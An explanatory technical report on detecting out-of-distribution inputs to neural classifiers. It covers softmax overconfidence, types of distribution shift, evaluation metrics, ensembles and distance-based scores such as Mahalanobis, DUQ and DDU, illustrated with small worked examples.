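# Can a Learned Codebook Tell When a Neural Classifier Faces Unfamiliar Inputs?

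## What does it mean for an input to be unfamiliar to a classifier?

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed list of classes. It learns to do this from training data, a large set of examples with their correct labels. The new inputs it is then used on usually resemble the training data, but sometimes they don't. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier to which users upload selfies. Most classifiers rest on a closed-world assumption, that every future input will come from the same source as the training data, which would make a "none of these" option unnecessary. Detecting inputs that break this assumption has been called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection since 2017. One proposed method stores a compressed summary of the training data, called a codebook, and treats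 a large distance between an input and the codebook as a warning.

### Two stages and no way to decline

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write a classifier as two functions, one applied after the other. The first is the encoder. It takes the input and produces a vector of numbers *h*, the features. The second is the final classification layer, which computes one number per class from the features. That number is the class's logit, and in the usual case it is a weighted sum:

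*z*ₖ = *w*ₖ · *h* + *b*ₖ

Here *w*ₖ is a vector of weights for class *k* and *b*ₖ is a constant, and training sets both. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The prediction is the class with the largest *p*ₖ, and that largest value commonly serves as the classifier's confidence.

Suppose a classifier for cats and dogs receives a photograph of an aeroplane. The encoder computes features for it as it would for any image. One feature increases with the length of whatever sticks out at the front, because long snouts were associated with the label "dog" in training. The aeroplane's nose gives that feature a high value, and the logits are 1 for cat and 4 for dog. Softmax then gives "dog" a probability of exp(4) / (exp(1) + exp(4)), or about 95%.

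The example comes from Li and colleagues, though the numbers are invented, and the classifier in it is not malfunctioning. Training rewarded the encoder for features that separate cats from dogs, not for features that separate either from aeroplanes. The softmax formula has no term for "neither". Since the two probabilities must sum to one, the larger can't fall below 50% (with *K* classes the floor is 1/*K*). Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits, so −9 and −6 would have given the same 95% as 1 and 4. The 95% therefore measures only how strongly the classifier favours "dog" over "cat", which can be high even when the input is neither.

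### Kinds of unfamiliar input

Training data are a sample from a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. An input is familiar, or in-distribution (ID), if it comes from that same distribution, and unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it comes from a different one. A new photograph of a tabby is therefore familiar to the cat-dog classifier, even though the classifier has never seen it. Familiar inputs can also be rare. If the photographers who supplied the training data occasionally came across hairless cats, a hairless cat is familiar too. Li and colleagues make this point to distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection, which looks for inputs that differ markedly from the other data, whatever distribution they came from.

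One awkward consequence is that the same image can count as familiar or unfamiliar, depending on which of two overlapping distributions produced it. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, offers a stricter definition that removes the overlap. A distribution counts as OOD only if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the training distribution has practically none. Photographs of cars meet this condition when the training data are labelled pictures of animals, because the training distribution gives zero probability to a picture of a car labelled *car*.

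A distribution can differ from the training distribution in two main ways. Semantic shift introduces classes that the classifier never learned, so no available label is right, as with the aeroplane. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not their correct labels, as when the cat-dog classifier receives a cartoon of a dog. Formally, it changes the distribution of inputs *P*(*x*) while *P*(*y*|*x*), the distribution of labels for a given input, stays fixed. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with a driving system. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the training data contained no bicycles. Nightfall is a covariate shift because the categories on the road stay the same, though the system may handle them worse.

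Much of the literature reserves "OOD" for semantic shift. *OpenOOD v1.5* counts a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution because a good classifier should still call it a dog. Below, "unfamiliar" covers both kinds of shift, and the kind is named where the difference matters. It often matters because a system's owner would normally want an alarm for the aeroplane and a correct answer for the blurry dog.

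The line between the two kinds is not always clear. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) gives the example of a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles that receives a cat. The cat is a new class according to the labels. But the classifier may have learned to separate animals from vehicles, in which case the cat is just an unusual-looking animal, and so a covariate shift. Class names can also mislead. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has a class "scuba diver" in its standard 1,000-class version and a class "aqualung" only in the full version. Nearly every picture in either class shows a diver wearing an aqualung, so a test that treats "aqualung" as new would penalise a detector for accepting pictures of scuba divers.

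Researchers also grade semantic shifts by how closely the new inputs resemble the training data. A fox would be near OOD for the cat-dog classifier, and a photograph of a house number would be far OOD. There is no agreed criterion for separating the two. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues go by content. They count pictures of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. ImageNet's thousand classes leave no obvious gap in meaning, so there they go by how well existing detectors perform on each dataset, which makes far OOD easier to detect by definition. *COOkeD* (2025) instead defines near OOD as semantic shift alone and far OOD as semantic shift plus a considerable covariate shift. "Near OOD" results from different papers may therefore describe different situations.

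### Three questions about one input

The word "uncertain" conflates whether an input comes from another distribution, whether its label is ambiguous, and whether the classifier's prediction for it is wrong. Almost any combination of these can occur, as some inputs to the cat-dog classifier show.

| Input and prediction | Unfamiliar? | Label ambiguous? | Prediction wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photo of a tabby, "cat" | No | No | No |
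| Ordinary photo of a small terrier, "cat" | No | No | Yes |
| Photo of a cat and a dog together, as in some training images, "dog" | No | Yes | Depends on the recorded label |
| Cartoon of a dog, "dog" | Yes, covariate shift | No | No |
| Aeroplane, "dog" | Yes, semantic shift | Neither label applies | Yes |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, separate the first question from the third by the label used to grade the answers. An "outlier label" records whether the input came from a different source than the training data, and is the same for every classifier. A "failure label" records whether a given classifier got the input wrong, so it can vary between classifiers. Under pure semantic shift, the two labels agree on every new input, because every class the classifier can choose is wrong. Under covariate shift, they can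 differ. For example, a classifier for apes and bears may correctly label an ape whose breed never appeared in training. Flagging that picture would be correct under the outlier label but a false alarm under the failure label.

Jaeger and colleagues object that many papers state that they aim to catch a classifier's errors but then evaluate their methods on outliers. This objection is hard to answer when catching errors is the aim. But answering the first question is also useful for other purposes, such as collecting examples of new categories so that the classifier can learn them later. This report calls the third question misclassification prediction, which means using a score to tell a classifier's wrong answers from its right ones.

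The second question leads to the distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data or knowledge. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) give what amounts to a practical test for telling them apart. Adding the input to the training set and retraining reduces epistemic uncertainty about that input but not aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many such digits the classifier trains on. If a digit classifier is given a picture of a shirt, the relevant uncertainty is epistemic. They add that aleatoric uncertainty has no meaning for the shirt, since it concerns how labels vary for a given input, and the shirt has probability zero under the training distribution.

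Softmax probabilities from one network can't settle which kind is present, and a small example shows why comparing several networks might. Train two networks separately on the same data. On one image both return 50% cat and 50% dog. On another image the first returns 100% cat and the second 100% dog. The average is 50/50 both times, but in the first case the networks agree that the image is ambiguous, and in the second they contradict each other. A common formula turns this into numbers by means of entropy, a measure of spread that is 0 bits for a certain answer and 1 bit for an even split between two classes:

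entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the predictions + disagreement

The sum is 1 + 0 = 1 for the first image and 0 + 1 = 1 for the second. The first term is the average entropy, which represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is the disagreement between the networks, which represents epistemic uncertainty. A set of networks used this way is called a deep ensemble.

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall on either side depending on the model and on what it measures. The standard example is a coin toss. The outcome is random to an onlooker, but a physicist who could in principle have measured the throw would attribute the uncertainty to ignorance.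 Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, go further, finding that researchers use each word for several different quantities and that, with limited data, the disagreement term can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove.

Epistemic uncertainty is more closely related to unfamiliarity, but they aren't the same. The hairless cat is familiar, but a classifier that trained on only two hairless cats may still have a good deal of epistemic uncertainty about a third.

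### From a score to an alarm

Every OOD detection method gives each input a single score, such as one minus the softmax confidence, the disagreement of an ensemble, or a distance. In this report, a higher score means a more unfamiliar input, though some papers use the opposite convention. An input is flagged if its score is above a threshold and accepted otherwise. To set the threshold, an engineer can score a batch of familiar inputs kept out of training and pick the value below which, say, 95% of the scores fall. This requires no examples of unfamiliar inputs, which is useful because nobody knows in advance what those will be.

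Two measures summarise how well a score does the job, and ten invented scores are enough to compute both.

- Familiar inputs: 1, 2, 4, 5, 7
- Unfamiliar inputs: 4, 6, 8, 9, 10

AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, with ties counting half. Five unfamiliar and five familiar inputs make 25 pairs. The unfamiliar 4 is higher than the familiar 1 and 2 and ties with the familiar 4, which adds 2.5. The 6 is higher than four familiar scores, and the 8, 9 and 10 are each higher than all five. The total is 2.5 + 4 + 15 = 21.5, so the AUROC is 21.5 / 25 = 0.86. Perfect separation would give 1, and random scoring would give 0.5 on average. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic". This curve plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the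 probability defined above.

FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95%, uses only one threshold. It is the share of unfamiliar inputs accepted as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. With five familiar inputs, accepting four would reach only 80%, so the threshold has to accept all five, which puts it at 7. It then also accepts the unfamiliar inputs with scores of 4 and 6, so FPR@95 is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

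The same ten numbers give a respectable-sounding AUROC of 0.86 and a poor FPR@95 of 40%, meaning that the detector misses 40% of the unfamiliar inputs. FPR@95 depends heavily on the few familiar inputs with the highest scores. If the familiar input that scored 7 had scored 5, AUROC would have risen only to 0.90, but FPR@95 would have halved to 20%. FPR@95 also depends on which inputs count as positives. Zhang and colleagues treat unfamiliar inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which is 60% on the toy list. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

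Neither measure depends on how often unfamiliar inputs occur. Suppose 10 inputs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, and a detector with an FPR@95 of 40% runs at its 95% threshold. It catches about 6 of the 10, but it also flags 5% of the other 9,990, which is about 500 false alarms.

### Calibration is not ranking

A softmax confidence looks like a probability, and we can check whether it behaves like one. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) applied to neural networks. It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. For example, suppose a classifier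 makes 50 predictions with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. If 40 of the first group and 30 of the second are correct, the gaps are 10 points and 0, and the error is 5 points.

Brom (2026) stresses in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* that calibration describes groups of predictions, not any single prediction. Calibration is also independent of ranking, which is how reliably right answers score above wrong ones. Jaeger and colleagues show that either can be perfect while the other fails. A cat-dog classifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% for every image is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for picking out the errors. Another that reports 52% whenever it is right and 51% whenever it is wrong is badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would catch every mistake. Fixing calibration doesn't improve ranking, because any rescaling that keeps the scores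 in the same order leaves every pairwise comparison, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

An alarm only needs to rank the inputs worth flagging above the rest. A distance from a codebook can therefore work well with a threshold even though it isn't a probability, provided that those inputs lie farther from the codebook than the others. Softmax confidence cannot be calibrated under semantic shift. The cat-dog classifier is never right about aeroplanes, so a calibrated confidence would be zero, but with two classes softmax confidence is always at least 50%.

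## Does low confidence reveal an unfamiliar input?

Every classifier already produces one possible warning sign, its confidence, which tends to fall on unfamiliar inputs. But confidence also falls on many familiar inputs and stays high on some unfamiliar ones, so a threshold on it can't fully separate the two, and a codebook may still be useful.

### Four scores from one set of logits

Four confidence scores are common, and all of them need only the logits *z*ₖ or the softmax probabilities *p*ₖ. With signs chosen so that a higher value means a more unfamiliar input, they are:

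- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): 1 − maxₖ *p*ₖ
- Entropy: −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ
- Maximum logit: −maxₖ *z*ₖ
- Energy: −ln Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

The aeroplane in the cat-dog example had logits of 1 for cat and 4 for dog, which softmax turns into 4.7% and 95.3%. Its MSP score is 1 − 0.953, or about 0.05. Its entropy is 0.047 × 4.40 + 0.953 × 0.07, or about 0.28 bits. Its maximum-logit score is −4, and its energy is −ln(2.7 + 54.6), or about −4.05. The table compares these scores with those for two other invented pairs of logits.

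| Input | Logits (cat, dog) | MSP | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 1, 4 | 0.05 | 0.28 | −4 | −4.05 |
| Aeroplane, both logits 10 lower | −9, −6 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 6 | 5.95 |
| Familiar photo of a cat and a dog together | 4, 4 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −4 | −4.69 |

MSP and entropy, which are computed from softmax, can't distinguish the first two rows. They also rank the familiar photo as far more unfamiliar than either aeroplane. The maximum logit and the energy retain the overall level of the logits, and here the energy correctly ranks the familiar photo as the least unfamiliar. This is partly luck, because the usual training loss depends on the logits only through softmax. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly push the level up on familiar inputs or down on others.

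All four scores come from a network that learned to estimate *P*(*y*|*x*), how the labels are distributed for a given input. How often such inputs occur is a separate matter. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, write down the score that an ideal detector would use instead:

*p*_ood(*x*) / *p*_id(*x*)

The best score for detecting unfamiliar inputs is the input's probability density among unfamiliar inputs divided by its density among familiar ones. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, shows that no other score catches more unfamiliar inputs at the same rate of false alarms. Suppose one kind of image makes up 1 in 1,000 familiar inputs and 1 in 10 unfamiliar ones. The ratio is 100, whether the familiar images of that kind are all dogs or half dogs and half cats. A good classifier's confidence would be near 100% in the first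 case and near 50% in the second.

### Confidence far from the training data

In a large class of networks, confidence rises as inputs get farther from anything in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common building block that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

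A network made of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear. It divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Multiplying an input *x* by a growing number α moves it outward in a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't return to a region it has left. Because there are finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows.

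Suppose, ignoring the constants, that the dog logit rises by 0.5 for each unit of α and the cat logit by 0.2. At α = 10 the gap is 3 and softmax gives 95% for dog. At α = 20 the gap is 6 and the confidence is 99.8%, and it approaches 100% as α grows. Hein and colleagues show that this happens for almost every starting input under a mild condition, that no two classes have exactly the same rates of change throughout the region. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant to make the probabilities less extreme, only delays the rise. If the winning logit increases along the path, as it does here, the maximum logit and the energy also make the input look increasingly familiar.

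Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images can't be scaled indefinitely, which limits how far this result applies to them. Hein and colleagues therefore took random noise images and looked for the smallest α that pushed confidence to 99.9%. The median was only 1.5 for a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, compared with 8.1 for CIFAR-10. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid range of pixel values, at least 98.7% of them still got a confidence above 95% on each of four networks. The problem therefore also occurs with valid images, though most systems don't have to worry about this kind of noise.

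Softmax confidence did better on ordinary images from other datasets. The table gives some of the results for normally trained networks. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes.

| Trained on | Unfamiliar inputs | Mean confidence, familiar | Mean confidence, unfamiliar | AUROC | FPR@95 |
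|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 99% | 65% | 0.97 | 12% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 73% | 0.94 | 35% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95% | 80% | 0.85 | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75% | 57% | 0.71 | 87% |

Mean confidence is lower on the unfamiliar images in every row. But the CIFAR-100 classifier, which misclassifies about a third of its familiar test images, also has low confidence on many familiar images, and its scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap heavily.

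Training can lower confidence on chosen kinds of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data, altered them to maximize the network's confidence, and trained the network to give every class equal probability on them. This raised the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC against house numbers from 0.85 to 0.98. The AUROC against CIFAR-100, which looks much more like CIFAR-10, barely changed (0.856 before and 0.852 after). Scaling could still drive this network to 99.9% confidence, though this took a larger α. Li and colleagues found that using real images as the outliers improved detection of most semantic shifts but reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%.

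Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which compute each logit from the input's distances to stored training points. Each point's contribution shrinks towards zero as the input moves away from it. When the input is far from every stored point, all the logits are therefore close to zero, and softmax gives the classes nearly equal probabilities.

### Ambiguous familiar inputs and confident mistakes

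Li and colleagues tested both ways in which confidence can mislead. To test low confidence on familiar inputs, they used the many ImageNet photographs that show objects from several of its classes, which they identified from human annotations in earlier work. A picture of a desk may contain a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, and softmax has to divide the probability among them. Across five networks, these multi-label images had clearly higher scores than other familiar images. When the researchers compared them with ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from classes outside the standard thousand, the AUROC was only about 0.6. This means that in about four out of ten pairs of one multi-label image and one ImageNet-OOD image, the familiar image had the higher score.

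Collecting more images of desks wouldn't help, because the low confidence on them is correct. A classifier's mistakes can have a similar effect. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that when classifiers are trained on data with some wrong labels, their low-confidence errors on familiar inputs score in the same range as unfamiliar inputs.

It is easy to make a classifier confident on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to separate cars from trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. It labelled many of them as trucks, with about the same confidence as for real trucks. This also happens with large networks. For ImageNet classifiers, all four scores did about as well as chance at identifying unfamiliar inputs from the "striped" class of Textures, a dataset of close-up surfaces and patterns.

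Their broadest test covered 14 ImageNet networks of different designs and three unfamiliar datasets: ImageNet-OOD, Textures and the plant and animal photographs of iNaturalist. The average FPR@95 for MSP was 66.5%, and the other three scores also averaged over 60%. A detector with random scores would have an FPR@95 of 95%, since it would accept the same share of familiar and unfamiliar images. The MSP alarm catches about a third of the unfamiliar images while flagging 5% of the familiar ones. That is much better than random scoring, but a poor basis for a system in which a missed input is dangerous.

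The researchers repeated the test on text with BART, a language model trained on pairs of sentences to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96.3% of familiar pairs. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, they report an FPR@95 above 0.95, which is no better than chance. On QNLI, which consists of questions about Wikipedia articles, they report an FPR@95 above 0.92, though their detailed results give 0.83 to 0.88. SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so it is a covariate shift, and a classifier that is confident on it may also be right. The QNLI result is therefore stronger evidence that low confidence fails to reveal unfamiliar inputs, even at the lower figures.

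### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble shows how much a network's confidence depends on chance in training, which can't be seen from a single network's confidence. An engineer trains several copies of the same network on the same data, starting each from different random weights. The copies tend to give similar outputs on familiar inputs, but they may disagree on other inputs, where the training data constrain them less. At test time, every copy processes the input, and the ensemble's prediction is the average of their softmax probabilities. Training and running five networks therefore takes about five times as much computation as one.

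For *M* networks with predictions *p*₁ to *p*_M and average *p̄*, the earlier split of entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts becomes:

H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ H(*p*ₘ) + (1/*M*) Σₘ KL(*p*ₘ ‖ *p̄*)

H is entropy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The KL term measures the disagreement between the networks and is usually called mutual information.

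Suppose three networks give the aeroplane a probability of 95%, 60% and 10% of being a dog. The average is 55%, and its entropy is 0.99 bits. The separate predictions have entropies of 0.29, 0.97 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.58. The remaining 0.42 bits are mutual information. The first network alone would have classified the aeroplane as a dog with 95% confidence, but the disagreement between the networks reveals that the input is unfamiliar.

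Deep ensembles also have a Bayesian interpretation. Given the training data, Bayes' rule assigns a probability, called the posterior, to every possible setting of a network's weights. The ideal prediction would average the predictions from all settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. This would take far too much computation, but a deep ensemble approximates it by averaging over a few good settings.

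Ensembles can improve the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in their software package, *probly*, to compare many methods on ImageNet with the same type of network. Deep ensembles clearly beat a single network on far OOD inputs, but the single network was "highly competitive" at abstaining on inputs it would get wrong. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) similarly reports that mutual information is the more informative score for unfamiliar inputs, while MSP is better for predicting misclassification, because errors also come from aleatoric uncertainty.

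How well an ensemble's disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs depends on how it is measured. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained ensembles on CIFAR-10 and tested them on three unfamiliar datasets. Mutual information reached AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87. A measure that is zero whenever all networks prefer the same class reached only 0.76 to 0.78, since it ignores wide differences in confidence among networks that agree on "dog". MSP from the single CIFAR-10 network of Hein and colleagues had AUROCs of about 0.85 and 0.86 on two of the same datasets. The networks and training differed, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign of a large advantage for ensembles on small images.

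### What happens as the training data grow

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty can't measure unfamiliarity, because it can vanish while unfamiliar inputs remain. Training on more data of the familiar kind reduces this uncertainty. With unlimited data, the posterior would narrow to a single setting of the weights, and the mutual information would be zero for every input. Yet an aeroplane would be as unfamiliar to a cat-dog classifier as before.

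They illustrate this with features from a network trained on ImageNet. They trained a single linear layer on these features to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and described the uncertainty about its weights with a Laplace approximation, which finds the best setting of the weights and places a bell curve around it. The curve is narrower when the data constrain the weights more tightly. As they added training data, the curve narrowed and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of an ordinary layer with one fixed setting of the weights.

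A Bayesian last layer, which Gillis and Trappenberg list as a remedy for the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from the data, can become less effective as the dataset grows. Suppose the cat-dog classifier has few training images, and the gap between its dog and cat logits for an aeroplane averages 3, with a standard deviation of 4 (these numbers are invented). Averaging the softmax probability over this spread gives about 75% for dog, whereas a fixed gap of 3 would give 95%. With a hundred times as many images of cats and dogs, the standard deviation typically shrinks to a tenth, or 0.4, and the average rises to about 95%.

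But unlimited familiar data remove uncertainty about a network's outputs on unfamiliar inputs only if any two settings of the weights that agree on every familiar input also agree on all other inputs. A linear layer on fixed features comes close to meeting this condition if familiar inputs vary in every direction of the feature space. A large network trained from scratch generally doesn't meet it, so the members of a deep ensemble could keep disagreeing about aeroplanes no matter how many images of cats and dogs they train on. The Laplace experiment doesn't show whether, or how quickly, a deep ensemble's disagreement on unfamiliar inputs shrinks as familiar data increase.

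Even if the warning never fades, disagreement about labels is a different quantity from the density ratio, and there is evidence that the difference matters in practice. Paplhám and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as regret, meaning how much worse the classifier's prediction is than the best possible one for that input. They estimated regret using images that many people had labelled, including about fifty labels for each CIFAR-10 test image. They then ranked fourteen uncertainty methods by how well they identified regret, and again by how well they detected unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-10 the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 for near OOD and 0.04 for far OOD, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlations were higher on a dataset of faces labelled by apparent age, at 0.64 and 0.47. A method can therefore be good at estimating regret and still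 be mediocre at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

### Replies to the objection

The objection holds even if confidence scores work about as well as anything else, because a score can match the alternatives and still miss two thirds of the unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues concede that simple methods such as MSP tend to achieve state-of-the-art results even on more sophisticated benchmarks, and give this as a reason for choosing MSP as their main example. It is a good argument for trying MSP first if an engineer has to pick a detector today.

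Another reply is that some of the failures are due to flawed benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports that a detector for unfamiliar documents had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than chance, because the supposedly unfamiliar class, memos, had been in the training data. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. But Balachandran considers this finding complementary to Li and colleagues' argument. In 19 settings without such a leak, a simple classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only to familiar data matched it.

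Other papers that discuss the argument mostly accept it but differ over what to do next. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) keeps OOD detection as a test of epistemic uncertainty despite its known limits, because it shows differences between methods that other tests don't. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) rejects OOD detection as a test, arguing that an input's origin is a separate question from how uncertain its label is. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) doesn't claim to resolve the issue, but notes that its method, unlike an ensemble, explicitly compares each new input with the training data.

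## What can be stored of the training data, and how is distance to it measured?

To measure how far an input is from the training data, an engineer has to keep some record of that data after training. The record can be as large as the data or as small as one point per class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) used a CIFAR-10 classifier that computes 512 features per image. Storing the features of all 50,000 training images takes 25.6 million numbers, while storing only the average features for each of the ten classes takes 5,120.

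Most of these methods compare features instead of raw pixels. Moving a dog a few pixels to the left in a photograph changes most of the pixel values, but a good encoder still produces nearly the same features.

Distance from the training data roughly indicates only one of the two densities in the previous section's ideal ratio, the density of familiar inputs, which is usually low far from the training examples. Ranking inputs by that density alone would be the best any feature-based score could do if unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over the feature space, but in practice they aren't.

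### Class centres

A very small record is the average feature vector of each class, or class centre. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, add a single covariance matrix *S*, which describes how widely, and in which directions, features spread around their class centres. For an input with features *h* and class centres *μ*_c, the score is

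min_c (*h* − *μ*_c)ᵀ *S*⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*_c)

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, which measures distance in units of the usual spread. Suppose the cat-dog classifier has only two features, with cats centred on (0, 0) and dogs on (6, 0). Within each class, the first feature has a standard deviation of 2 and the second 0.5, and the two vary independently. An input at (−3, 0) is 3 units from the cat centre and scores 3² / 2² = 2.25. An input at (0, 2) is only 2 units away but scores 2² / 0.5² = 16. The second input is more unusual because cats often differ from their centre by 3 units in the first feature but almost never by 2 units in the second.

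The formula also accounts for correlation between features. If both features had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, an input displaced from the centre by (1, 1) would score 1.1, and one displaced by (1, −1) would score 10.

Lee and colleagues justify the score by assuming that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions, with the same covariance for every class. Then the log density of *h* in class *c* is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, plus a constant. Multiplying out the square gives a term *h*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*h* that is the same for every class, so softmax cancels it. The remaining terms form a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what an ordinary final layer computes. The cancelled term grows when an input moves away from all the classes at once, so the Mahalanobis score keeps information that softmax discards.

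Gaussian features would suit a softmax classifier, but so would features with other distributions. Sun and colleagues tested the features of a trained network and found that they did not follow a Gaussian distribution in any class. The score can still be useful if the features are roughly Gaussian.

The Mahalanobis score requires one pass through the training data and doesn't change the network. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on photographs of house numbers (SVHN), Lee and colleagues' results correspond to an FPR@95 of 67.5% for MSP and 45.5% for the plain Mahalanobis score. Two additions reduced the Mahalanobis figure to 3.6%. One changes every pixel slightly in the direction that shrinks the distance, which separated familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly in their tests. The other combines scores from several layers of the network. Mukhoti and colleagues object that the competitive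 results depend on such additions and on tuning with unfamiliar data, but Lee and colleagues report that the method performed as well when tuned on familiar data alone.

Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ) makes class centres part of the classifier. van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, removed the softmax layer and gave each class a centre *e*_c and a weight matrix *W*_c. The network's output for class *c* is

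*K*_c = exp(−‖*W*_c *h* − *e*_c‖² / (2*nσ*²))

where *n* is the length of the centre vector and *σ* sets how quickly the output falls with distance. This is a radial basis function. It equals 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away. With *σ* = 0.1, the value they used, an average squared difference of 0.01 per dimension gives an output of 0.61, and one of 0.09 gives 0.01. The class with the largest output is the prediction, and one minus that output can serve as the score.

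Unlike softmax outputs, these outputs don't have to sum to one, so an aeroplane could get 0.02 for cat and 0.03 for dog. Training treats each output as the answer to a yes-or-no question about one class, and slowly moves each centre towards the average of its class's current features. Van Amersfoort and colleagues took the rule for moving the centres from vector quantization, the compression method described below.

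DUQ distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.927, compared with 0.906 for a softmax network and 0.933 for an ensemble of five. Its outputs were close to 1 for most CIFAR-10 images but spread over the whole range for house numbers.

DUQ can mistake ambiguous familiar inputs for unfamiliar ones. If a photograph of a cat and a dog together lands halfway between two distant centres, both outputs are small, and the photograph looks as unfamiliar as one of an aeroplane. Training can avoid this by moving the centres closer together, but the score still doesn't separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, as Hofman and colleagues also note. DUQ is also hard to train with many classes. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that the original training procedure failed to produce a reasonable model on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet.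 End-to-end training worked only after changes to the procedure and careful tuning.

### Fitted densities

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), by Mukhoti and colleagues, keeps the softmax layer and fits a separate Gaussian to each class after training. The score is the negative logarithm of the combined density:

−ln Σ_c *π*_c N(*h*; *μ*_c, *S*_c)

Here *π*_c is the share of training images in class *c*, and N is the Gaussian density with that class's centre and covariance. Using a separate covariance for each class lets DDU distinguish between inputs that have the same Mahalanobis score. For example, suppose half the training images are cats and half are dogs, and a one-dimensional feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for cats, and a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for dogs. The shared variance would be 5, so inputs at 4 and −4 would both have a Mahalanobis score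 of 16 / 5 = 3.2. DDU gives 4.7 to the input at 4, which is two standard deviations from the dogs' mean, and 9.6 to the input at −4, which is at least four from either mean.

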